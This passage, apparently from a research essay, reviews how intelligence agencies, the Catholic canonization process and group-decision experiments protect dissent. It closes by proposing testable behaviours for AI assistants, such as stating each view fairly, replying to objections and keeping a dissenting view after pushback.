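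The Israeli unit got a more direct test in 2023. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12, the unit's head warned four times in the weeks before Hamas's 7 October attack that the group might soon act. He circulated papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and spoke at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th and at a debate before the head of military intelligence on the 27th.

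His warnings challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. He identified the attacker, a motive and a rough time, but the words quoted from him do not give a date, scale or method, and "confrontation" could equally describe another round of rocket fire.

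The evidence has other weaknesses. It comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, after the outcome was known. To judge how well the unit forecasts, we would also need to know how often it had raised false alarms.

The episode is better evidence about how dissent is delivered. The objection reached the right people within a week, on paper and in person, but did not change the army's assessment. They may have found the argument weak, or they may have discounted it because disagreeing was the officer's job. The Times of Israel mentions no written reply. If his superiors had been under a duty to answer with reasons, we could tell which it was.

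### Rules for every analyst

Special units can examine only a few papers, so the United States also has standards that apply to all of them. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It instructs analysts to keep their judgments independent of politics, assess plausible alternative explanations and describe what evidence would make an alternative more likely. They must still put a clear main message first, and must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

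The directive also assigns percentage ranges to words for probability, so that "likely", for example, means 55% to 80%. This helps readers understand uncertainty, but it can hide disagreement. Suppose half the agencies put the chance of a coup at 90% and the other half at 30%. The average is 60%, so an estimate could call the coup "likely" even though no agency's figure falls in that range. A separate rule covers such cases. It requires analysts to fully consider significant differences between agencies and bring them to readers' attention, but it does not require the majority to answer the minority in writing.

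An analyst who thinks a paper is biased or politicized can complain to an ombudsman, a senior official who advises analysts in confidence, arbitrates, makes recommendations and can open inquiries. Analysts outside the director's office must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they think those procedures will not keep the matter confidential. The ombudsman holds no other post in the director's office, but reports to one of the director's deputies.

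### Whether the techniques improve analysis

After the Iraq failure, the agencies trained many more analysts in "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods for questioning a conclusion. These include devil's advocacy, listing and checking one's assumptions, writing alternative scenarios, and giving two teams opposing cases to argue.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research institute RAND, examined finished intelligence papers and found these methods in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council and 8 of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The papers that used any of these methods considered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others described one future, in which present trends continued.

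This is modest support, because the reviewers relied on their own judgment of a small sample and did not check whether any of the papers proved accurate. Their criticism of one CIA paper is useful to anyone building an assistant. The paper presented the cases of a Team A and a Team B but did not indicate whether analysts actually disagreed or had argued opposite sides as an exercise. Readers need to know which, because only actual disagreement is evidence that the question is contested.

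Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) more directly on working analysts than any other technique. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative scores and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop her from collecting support for an answer she already likes.

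*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how this rule can mislead. If five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, its total is −2, because only negative scores count. If they score 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B, its total is −1, so the rule favours B even though almost no evidence supports it.

They tested the method on 50 British analysts, randomly assigning half to learn and use it. The others could work as they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man came from, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. If the facts are independent of one another, the correct probabilities, calculated from the figures supplied, are 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written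 work of the same 50 people, so the two papers report the same experiment.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between an analyst's ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

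ACH made analysts much better at recognizing which evidence mattered, but it did not make their conclusions more accurate. The differences in error, in the sums and in the choice of tribe are small enough to be due to chance. Only 5 of the 25 people trained in ACH followed its central rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tests how analysts applied the training more than the method itself. The experiment also gave everyone the four possible answers, so it cannot show whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which is the benefit that matters most for surfacing disagreement.

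Simple arithmetic helped far more. Mandel and colleagues first corrected each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%. Suppose an analyst answers 60%, 30%, 40% and 50% for the four tribes, in the order of the right answers above. These total 180%, so subtracting 20 points from each gives 40%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and her average error falls from 20.5 points to 13.5. For the real analysts, this step cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging all 50 corrected answers cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out random error, since averaging made random numbers more accurate by a similar amount.

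This supports blending when a question has a right answer. If people miss it in different directions, the average can be more accurate than most of their individual estimates. An assistant asked for a probability may do well to give a pooled figure, as long as it also tells the user how widely the estimates vary. The argument does not apply to disputes about values, such as the one over car-free streets.

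Researchers disagree about the wider evidence. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. It also found that conflict tends to improve analysis. Coulthart's later review reached a similar conclusion about ACH, which Mandel and colleagues call unwarranted because the studies were small, often lacked proper comparison groups and rarely measured accuracy.

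The RAND study conflicts with the other review on devil's advocacy. Artner and colleagues cite research in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in their original view. They still suggest using one to test judgments the agencies hold with high confidence. Both reviews could be right if an assigned critic improves a group's analysis without changing many minds. Laboratory studies of the role are a better guide than either review.

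Analysts often do not use the techniques. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, one in three said they never did. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts find the techniques too slow, but Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use. Analysts who had received training were more likely to use them.

### Protection since 2025

Written dissent depends on people who can displease others without serious consequences for themselves. Both American parties now say that politics is distorting intelligence, as *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (2025) observes, but they blame different people.

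In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, removed Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The council had recently rebutted President Donald Trump's claim that Venezuela's leader was overseeing an "invasion" by the gang Tren de Aragua, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). The administration had used such claims to justify deporting Venezuelan immigrants.

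Gabbard's office said the two opposed the president, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025). Her officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined Trump's agenda. They said she would bring the council directly into her office to prevent politicization, according to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council* (2025). Himes (2025), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, replied in *Letter from Ranking Member Himes to DNI Regarding NIC* that such a serious allegation against career officers required evidence.

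In this case, the government objected to a conclusion reached by the council that serves it. Protecting a minority from its colleagues would not have helped, because the council as a whole needed protection from its most powerful reader. That is closer to the problem of sycophancy in an assistant.

That August, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 people. Her stated reasons included politicizing intelligence, failing to safeguard information and violating professional standards. One of the 37, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, calls the decision arbitrary in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* and recalls learning of it from a friend who had seen Gabbard's post on X.

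The CIA (2026) announced on 20 February that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade, and Ratcliffe's deputy led an internal review that also concluded they fell short of professional standards and were not independent of politics. The agency released three of them, about women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic.

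The office of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, objected that political appointees on the board appeared to be dictating which analysis was acceptable (*Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). The committee's Republican chair, Tom Cotton, welcomed the decision and said he had complained for years about reports that contained no intelligence (Lyngaas, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) defends the analysis in the report on extremist women. Because only three of the reports were published, outsiders cannot check the decision on the other 16.

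Retracting a report leaves later readers with only the latest judgment. The CIA could instead have left the reports in place and attached the board's criticism, as an estimate includes an agency's dissent, so that readers could compare the two.

The director's office has also been shrinking. In June 2026 it fired six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (CBS News, 2026) cites a source who said these employees had no tasks or outdated ones. In July, acting director Bill Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). If lack of work was the reason, the June departures don't show how the office treats dissent.

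Even so, Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that intelligence officers are learning from the firings and lost clearances to keep silent. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who was herself fired, said in PBS's *Ousted transgender CIA officer warns White House politics undermining U.S. intelligence* that the government targets experts for who they are or for what they say.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* points out that these changes required no new law. ICD 203 requires analysts to ignore political preferences, but it gives the ombudsman who hears their complaints no power to stop a dismissal. Analysts have no protection as strong as a federal judge's life tenure. If they have become more cautious, their estimates will contain fewer dissents, and readers will not be able to tell whether analysts agree or are keeping quiet.

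## The devil's advocate in canonization and in experiments

The devil's advocate is named after an official of the Catholic Church, the Promoter of the Faith, a specialist in Church law who argued against declaring a person a saint. The office is usually dated to 1587, under Pope Sixtus V, though the first formal mention of such an officer comes from the reign of Leo X, who died in 1521. The Promoter looked for flaws in the candidate's character, gaps in the evidence and reasons to doubt the miracles. He did this for every candidate, whatever he thought of them, so the role was the original form of assigned dissent.

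The Church makes saints in two stages. Beatification lets Catholics in a particular place or religious order venerate the person in public, and canonization extends this to the whole Church. For a candidate who had not died a martyr, the traditional procedure went roughly as follows:

1. The postulator, who represented the people proposing the candidate, asked local bishops to take testimony about the candidate's life and miracles and to collect his or her writings.
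2. The bishops sent the results to the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican office in charge. An advocate for the candidate then prepared a printed file containing a summary of the evidence, an argument in favour, and replies to the Promoter's written objections. The cardinals received it 40 days before they met to decide whether to take the case further.
3. If the cardinals and the pope agreed to continue, the bishops held a second round of inquiries on the pope's authority. Judges confirmed that both rounds were valid only if the candidate's side had answered the Promoter's objections to them.
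4. The Congregation debated over three meetings whether the candidate had shown heroic virtue. The advocate printed a new file for each one. The case could move to the next meeting only if most of the consultors, the Congregation's expert advisers, decided that the replies had resolved the Promoter's difficulties. At the third meeting the pope presided, and both cardinals and consultors voted.
5. The alleged miracles went through the same sequence of meetings. The candidate needed at least two, and as many as four if the only evidence of virtue was hearsay. Two doctors gave written opinions, one chosen by the postulator and one by the Congregation.
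6. After a last vote on whether it was safe to proceed, the pope could beatify the candidate. Canonization required two more miracles and three more meetings to examine them.

This duty to answer was much stricter than the one American judges follow. By custom, a court's majority replies to a dissent, but nobody rules on whether the reply is adequate. In Rome, the candidate's side could not proceed until a third group had voted that its replies were adequate, and the Promoter could then raise further objections.

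The process was also slow, because one Promoter and one deputy wrote all the objections, and the Congregation, which also regulated worship, might hold as few as 16 of its larger meetings in a year. The Promoter objected every time, as the standing critic once proposed at the CIA would have, so the voters had to weigh each objection on its merits.

### What John Paul II changed in 1983

Earlier popes had begun to simplify the procedure. Pius XI set up a historical section in 1930 to study older cases, and Paul VI merged the two rounds of inquiries in 1969. John Paul II (1983), in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, repealed the remaining rules and replaced the contest between advocate and Promoter with a process closer to a research project.

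Under his rules, the local bishop gathers the evidence. A Vatican official called a relator then works with an outside collaborator to write the file on the candidate's life, following the standards of critical historical scholarship. In older cases, historians vote on the quality of the research. Theologians vote on the candidate, then cardinals and bishops vote, and the pope decides.

The office of devil's advocate, formally called the Promoter of the Faith, still exists, and Alberto Royo Mejía has held it since January 2023. *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints* (Barro and McCleary, 2017) goes too far in saying that John Paul II "eliminated" it, but the job has changed a great deal. The Promoter now chairs the theologians' meeting, votes in it and writes the report on it. He and the theologians study any controversial theological questions beforehand, and he later attends the cardinals'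 meeting as an expert without a vote. John Paul II's rules don't require the Promoter to oppose a candidate, or require anyone to answer him if he does.

The case against the candidate now appears in the file only if the relator puts it there. He is in much the same position as an assistant that writes both sides of a dispute by itself. The quality of the objections depends on how hard one author looks for them, and readers cannot easily tell which ones are missing.

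The Church can still invite outside critics. Before Mother Teresa's beatification in 2003, it interviewed the writer Christopher Hitchens, an atheist and one of her harshest critics. Hitchens believed what he said, which nobody could assume of the old Promoter. But the Promoter had a standing right to object, while Hitchens could take part only because officials chose to ask him.

### Whether a weaker Promoter led to more saints

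A popular account holds that once the Church had weakened its devil's advocate, it began producing saints in bulk. The numbers certainly rose. These rates, worked out from Barro and McCleary's counts, leave out martyrs, whom the Church often honours in large groups:

| Pope | Beatified per year | Canonized per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pius XI (1922–39) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Pius XII (1939–58) | 1.9 | 1.5 |
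| John XXIII (1958–63) | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Paul VI (1963–78) | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| John Paul II (1978–2005) | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Benedict XVI (2005–13) | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| Francis (to 2016) | 9.2 | 8.7 |

Some candidates also became saints much faster. Since 1590 the average time between death and canonization has been almost 200 years, but John Paul II himself was canonized nine years after he died. The average wait among people beatified but not yet canonized fell from 75 years in 1978 to 28 in 2005. This is weak evidence of a general acceleration, because most of the fall must come from the hundreds of newly beatified people, who had not had time to wait long.

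*Martyrs and Confessors* (McCleary and Barro, 2022) does not give the Promoter much of the credit. It singles out two other changes that accompanied the reform. The Church cut the waiting period before a case could begin from 50 years after death to 5, and the number of miracles required at each stage from two to one.

Martyrs offer a rough check on the second of these, because a martyr needs no miracle to be beatified. If halving the number of miracles were the whole explanation, beatifications of martyrs should have stayed level. Instead they rose from about 10 a year between 1901 and 1977 to about 40 a year under John Paul II. Nearly half of the martyrs he beatified were victims of the Spanish Civil War, whom Paul VI had ruled out of consideration until 50 years after their deaths. Without them, John Paul II still beatified about 21 martyrs a year, twice the earlier rate. The miracle rule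 can't account for that increase, but the shorter wait, the weaker Promoter and the pope's own wishes are all possible explanations.

There is good evidence that the pope's wishes help explain the rise. Barro and McCleary allowed for the number of Catholics in each region, the length of each pope's reign and several other influences. They found that John Paul II beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes and Benedict XVI four times as many, although both worked under the 1983 procedure for most or all of their reigns. John Paul II wanted saints from parts of the world that had few, and he often travelled to beatify them where they had lived. Barro and McCleary favour a different explanation, competition from Protestant churches, but this raised the number of beatifications by as much as 50% in some cases, far too little to account for a fivefold rise.

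Canonizations later increased for a simpler reason: more people had already been beatified and were awaiting canonization. Their number grew from 105 in 1978 to 344 in 2005 and 399 in 2013. Benedict XVI canonized 42 people, about as many as one would expect from any earlier pope with so many candidates.

The weakening of the Promoter's role may still explain some of the increase. His objections may once have stopped unsuitable candidates, or they may have stopped hardly anyone but taken years to write and answer. It is impossible to tell which from the published counts, because they include only candidates who succeeded. A historian would need to know how many cases failed or stalled under each system, and why. The counts are also grouped by pope, so they combine John Paul II's four years under the old procedure with his 22 under the new one.

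### The dispute over Josemaría Escrivá

Josemaría Escrivá, the Spanish priest who founded the Catholic organization Opus Dei, was one of the first prominent candidates under the new rules. He died in 1975, the Vatican opened his case in 1981, John Paul II beatified him in 1992, and he became a saint in 2002. Opponents thought this was scandalously fast. But Thérèse of Lisieux had also become a saint about 27 years after her death, under the old procedure. Escrivá's own case had opened two years before the reform, when the 50-year wait was supposedly still in force, so the Vatican could evidently make exceptions to the old rules for a popular candidate.

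The more serious complaint was about which witnesses were heard. Kenneth Woodward, the religion editor of *Newsweek*, reported that the process had bypassed the devil's advocate and called no hostile witnesses. Several people who had known Escrivá well, including a former personal assistant and a woman who had worked in Opus Dei's central offices, said the tribunals refused to hear them. Escrivá's supporters replied that the tribunals had heard 92 witnesses, 11 of them former members, and had asked each one 252 questions, 10 of which were based on criticisms of him. Woodward said only one of the witnesses was really a critic. The two counts differ partly because a person can leave an organization without turning against its founder.

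Rafael Pérez, the judge of the Madrid tribunal, said that it listened only to credible people and not to those who "just want to cause harm". Any tribunal has to exclude malicious witnesses, but a committed opponent can look malicious to somebody who admires the candidate, and under the new rules no official had the job of insisting that the opponent be heard. Escrivá's postulator said that his team's 16 volumes included the published criticisms. This is better than leaving them out, but the candidate's own side still presented the case against him, whereas an American court would print the dissenter's own text.

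The new system did produce sincere dissent. *Newsweek* reported that two of the judges had not approved the case. An Italian journal, *Il Regno*, published one judge's confidential vote, which asked the Church to suspend the proceedings and complained that the file contained almost no testimony from critics. *Newsweek* named Luigi De Magistris, a senior Vatican official, as one of the two. According to the journalist John Allen, some observers believed that his career suffered for it, because he later held a post that normally leads to becoming a cardinal but retired without the title. He received it only in 2015. Whether or not those observers were right, the old office had an advantage here. The Church employed the Promoter to object, so nobody could hold his objections against him.

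Allen concluded that Opus Dei "may have played hard and fast, but they played by the rules". If so, the rules allowed a case to succeed with very little sincere opposition. The old Promoter might not have changed the outcome, since the pope plainly favoured Escrivá, and nobody can check whether the outcome was right.

### Groups that agree on the wrong answer

Psychologists avoid that last problem by giving groups a task with a known right answer. The most useful one for studying dissent is the hidden profile. Suppose, for example, three people must hire either Ann or Ben. All three know Ann's two strengths and Ben's one weakness. Each also knows one weakness of Ann's and one strength of Ben's that the other two don't know.

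| | What each person knows | What the three know together |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Ben | 1 strength, 1 weakness | 3 strengths, 1 weakness |

If every point matters equally, each person prefers Ann, so the vote would be unanimous. But Ben is the better choice, and the group can discover this only if its members tell one another what they know. Averaging opinions helped the British intelligence analysts, but it would not help this group, because all its members err in the same direction.

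Groups usually get this kind of task wrong. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option if every member had all the information, but only 18% did if the information was scattered among members. People in a group mostly mention facts that everyone already knows, because more members can bring them up, and they prefer facts that support their own choice. Many groups barely discuss the facts and decide by comparing preferences.

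*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement makes groups examine information more thoroughly. Groups of three students in Munich had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the information so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

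The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes, wrote down whom they preferred and handed the sheets back. The researchers used these preferences to put together groups that agreed and groups that did not. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and asked for a unanimous decision. Some groups, for comparison, had received all the information from the start. After discarding 14 groups because of problems with the video recordings, the researchers had results for 135:

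| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all three were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that in a quarter of the groups whose members disagreed and were all wrong, discussion led to a candidate nobody had favoured at the start. Counting or averaging their opening preferences could not have produced that answer. So a dissenting view can be worth hearing even when it is mistaken, because answering it brings out facts that nobody would otherwise have mentioned.

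A dissenter who was right helped much more. She could not prove her case alone, because she too had seen only three of the best candidate's seven good points, along with all three of his bad ones. Under standard models of group voting, one unsupported person would prevail no more than a third of the time, but these groups chose correctly 62% of the time. Overall, 43% of groups chose correctly whether they had split two against one or three ways.

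In the recordings, groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. They were also more likely to return to facts that only one member had known or that counted against the speaker's own preference. In one group that agreed, the members mentioned no facts at all and stopped once they found that they all liked the same person. Longer discussion alone probably does not improve decisions, because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite other experiments in which groups discussed more without deciding better.

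The result for mistaken dissent is less certain than it looks in the table, because the difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). If one more group in the first row had chosen correctly, p would have been about 0.11. The statistical evidence that having one member who is right helps is much stronger, but the researchers could not randomly assign students to favour the best candidate. They had to use the few who had picked him for themselves, and those students may have been more thoughtful or independent than the rest.

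Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Stasser and Titus had also tried to create disagreement, by giving some members information that favoured a different option, but those groups did no better (12% correct, against 24% for groups meant to agree). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this mostly failed to produce the intended disagreement, since at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the planned mix of preferences. In a 2002 experiment by some of the same researchers, half of the groups that split three ways found the right answer, compared with 5% of those that split two against one and none of those that agreed. With three people and three options, every three-way split included someone who was right, so the experiment could not show whether mistaken dissent helps.

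All this evidence comes from students who did not have to live with their decision or work together the next day, and who knew that a right answer existed. In established groups, disagreement also makes discussions longer, and members may come to like one another less and withdraw from the work. A group arguing over car-free streets also cannot look up the right answer afterward. The experiment is relevant to the factual part of such a dispute, where each side may know things that the other has not heard.

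### When everybody knows the critic is acting

The students in Munich believed what they argued, but a manager cannot order sincere dissent from a team that already agrees. The usual advice is to appoint a devil's advocate instead. In two 2001 studies, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who has spent much of her career studying dissent, worked with colleagues to compare sincere dissent with an appointed devil's advocate.

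The first study looked at what people thought after hearing either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt them to find more support for the view they already held. A sincere minority, by contrast, tends to make people consider the question from several directions, including options neither side has proposed. This is a problem for anyone who appoints a critic to open minds, and it fits research mentioned in the RAND study of intelligence techniques, in which an assigned critic sometimes left people surer of their original view.

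One possible explanation was that people did not know what the advocate really thought and assumed she was only pretending. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tried three versions of the role. In one, the group knew that the advocate held the position she defended. In another, they knew she held the opposite position, and in the third they did not know her view. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the sincere minority did better than all three versions of the advocate.

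The first version is the most informative because the advocate believed her own case and her listeners knew it. She was still less effective than a sincere dissenter, so the role itself seems to weaken the objection. Nemeth and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of imitating authenticity. Listeners who know that someone was asked to argue for a view may feel no need to wonder why she holds it. She also risks nothing by speaking, and the risk a sincere dissenter takes may help persuade people that an objection deserves attention.

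Nemeth's results bear on the puzzle of why one judge from another party changes how a panel votes. They suggest that replacing that judge with an assigned critic would lose something. They do not settle the matter, because Nemeth's participants were thinking up solutions, whereas the whistleblower account concerns judges who bend a rule they already know. An assigned checker may be perfectly able to catch that. Both studies also come from one research group, so independent replications would be more useful than tests of further versions of the role.

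Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still accept that assigned critics improve group decisions, and cite two reviews of the evidence, one of them Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. The reviews cover devil's advocacy and a related technique, dialectical inquiry, in which one side proposes a plan and the other argues for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Both techniques also structure the group's discussion, so some of the improvement may come from having a procedure to follow rather than from the objections.

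Which technique is better seems to depend on the group. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning problem and assigned each to one technique or the other. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. The researchers had also sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly the number of different considerations they bring to a problem. Among groups of people who scored low, those with a devil's advocate made worse recommendations and shared the discussion less equally than the others. The 25 groups were spread over four combinations of technique and complexity, with about six groups in each, so this result is a reason for caution more than an established exception. No group worked without a critic, so the study cannot show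 whether either technique was better than using neither.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied an earlier stage of the process, when groups look for information. People who agree tend to seek information that supports their choice, and the study considered genuine and contrived dissent as remedies. The 2006 paper cites it as evidence that people who encounter dissent become more open to unfamiliar facts that count against their preference.

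Together, the experiments are consistent with a ranking in which an assigned critic is better than no critic and a sincere dissenter is better still. The reviews compared assigned critics with ordinary discussion, Nemeth compared assigned critics with sincere ones, and the Munich experiment compared sincere disagreement with agreement. Because the studies used different tasks and measured different things, they don't show how much of the benefit of sincere dissent an assigned critic provides.

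The experiments suggest that a devil's advocate will fall short most when the right answer is not among the options a group is considering. Making a group defend its plan may well improve the plan's assumptions, as it did for Stone's groups, so an appointed critic is a reasonable way to test a conclusion. But the Munich groups in which everyone was initially wrong succeeded only by turning to a candidate whom nobody had proposed, and Nemeth's devil's advocates failed to stimulate this kind of wider thinking. The shortfall is still a prediction, since the Munich experiment had no assigned critics.

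A group that cannot recruit a sincere dissenter has other options. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, groups with a norm of critical discussion did better on hidden profiles. In the other, leaders who invited participation got better decisions than directive leaders when the leader's own information pointed to the wrong choice. Both approaches may work by encouraging people to voice doubts they already have. That would fit the view of the CIA managers who wanted analysts to challenge one another during drafting instead of appointing someone to do it.

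An assistant often doesn't need to imitate dissent, because it can report objections from people who actually hold them. But its user usually reads those objections alone, with nobody there to press the point or answer back. In some experiments, people encountered a dissenting opinion this way, for example on a sheet of paper, and then produced more and better solutions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to people who argue face to face. Likewise, a reader may not get as much from a paragraph about other people's disagreement as the students in the Munich groups got from discussing their own for 26 minutes.

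## Turning institutional mechanisms into target behaviours

A legislature can protect dissent by giving judges life tenure, but a developer can only shape what a model writes and check it. To copy a mechanism, the developer has to work out which part of it matters, whether a model can supply that part, and what a tester would see in an answer.

The table turns seven institutional mechanisms into target behaviours. In its last column, "proposed" means a published source recommends the behaviour for AI systems, and "inference" means the behaviour is extrapolated from the institutions' record and has not yet been tested.

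| Target behaviour | What does the work in the institution | What a model has or lacks | What a tester can check | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fair statement: put each view in terms its holders accept | Dissenting judges write their own text | It has learned from partisans' own writing, but no partisan checks its summary | People who hold the view recognize it as theirs | Proposed |
| 2. Reply: answer the strongest objection to the main conclusion | Silence would suggest that a court's majority has no answer | It can write a reply, but loses nothing if the reply is weak | The answer names the objection, then rebuts it with a reason or concedes something | Inference; Anthropic measures a weaker version |
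| 3. Opposing drafts: write the opposing cases before concluding | Voters in Rome saw objections and replies before they voted | It can draft each case separately, but one system usually writes them all | Weakening one draft changes the conclusion | Proposed and illustrated |
| 4. Triggered challenge: attack the draft conclusion if stakes, controversy or the cost of error is high | General Wilson's plan for the CIA saved the critic for papers worth the effort | It can object to anything cheaply, but may not know what the user has at stake | Challenges appear on high-stakes questions and not on routine ones | Challenge proposed and tried with groups; trigger is inference |
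| 5. Independence check: if all sources agree, ask whether they share an origin | The Talmud's rule treats a unanimous vote to convict as a warning | It can trace citations, but repeated runs share its errors | It counts ten copies of a report as one source and ten separate studies as ten | Inference |
| 6. Attribution: say who holds the dissent and how widely | Judges and agencies sign their dissents | It can look up surveys, but can also invent a figure | Each view has a named group of holders, and a sourced figure or an admission that there is none | Proposed |
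| 7. Persistence: keep the dissent when somebody pushes back | A published dissent stays on the record, and nobody can fire the judge for it | It has no job to lose, but it learned from raters' approval | After a complaint without new evidence, later answers and summaries still include the view | Proposed in general terms; the specific check is inference |

### Who decides whether a summary is fair

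In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. The accompanying evaluation measures other things, and another Claude model does the grading. A direct test would ask people who hold a view to grade Claude's summary of it.

In courts, dissenting judges write their own opinions. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different arrangement for AI constitutions, the documents of values and rules on which some developers train their models. If people still disagree about a provision after deliberating in good faith, the document would print a minority text beside the main one, with equal standing and a note of who advanced it and why. The same body would draft both texts, so that the minority would not lose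 the argument because a separate drafter wrote its text poorly. The paper cites the dissents of constitutional courts as a precedent. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues have used simulations to test whether the drafting process withstands bad-faith participants, but they have not tested the scheme on a model.

Like that drafting body, an assistant writes every side, and it might write the side it disfavours worse. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then argued both sides of these questions. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those against the model's own stance as clearer and more relevant than those for it. This is reassuring about drafting quality, but a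 model's rating cannot show whether the people who hold a view would accept the summary of it.

### A reply has to be able to fail

Anthropic's political test comes close to measuring the duty to answer. A grader checks whether a response acknowledges the other side, for example with a "however" or an "although". In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that this model did so more often than any other recent Claude model on the company's consumer site. But a model could do well on this measure by writing "although some people disagree" without answering their objections.

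Unlike a judge writing for the majority, a model doesn't risk losing a colleague's vote, and it always has the last word. Having the last word may be an unfair advantage, because it could make a weak reply look convincing. When Carro and colleagues had models speak in turn, the second speaker won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings.

Besides checking that the model replies to objections, a tester should look across many questions for cases where an objection narrowed the conclusion, attached a condition to it or overturned it. If there are none, the model is probably writing replies to defend conclusions it would have given anyway.

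Both leading companies also want their models to withhold opinions on contested moral or political questions by default, but an answer without an opinion can still leave out part of the disagreement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for how its models should behave, gives a sample answer on whether to tax the wealthy more. One paragraph presents the case for it, another the case against, and a last sentence mentions balancing revenue, economic impact and fairness. Neither paragraph responds to the other, so a reader cannot tell whether supporters have an answer to the worry that capital will leave the country.

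An assistant can fix this without taking sides. It can reach a conclusion about a factual part of the dispute, such as how much capital left after earlier tax rises, or recommend different options for people with different priorities. People can object to either kind of conclusion, and the assistant can reply.

### Work the reader does not see

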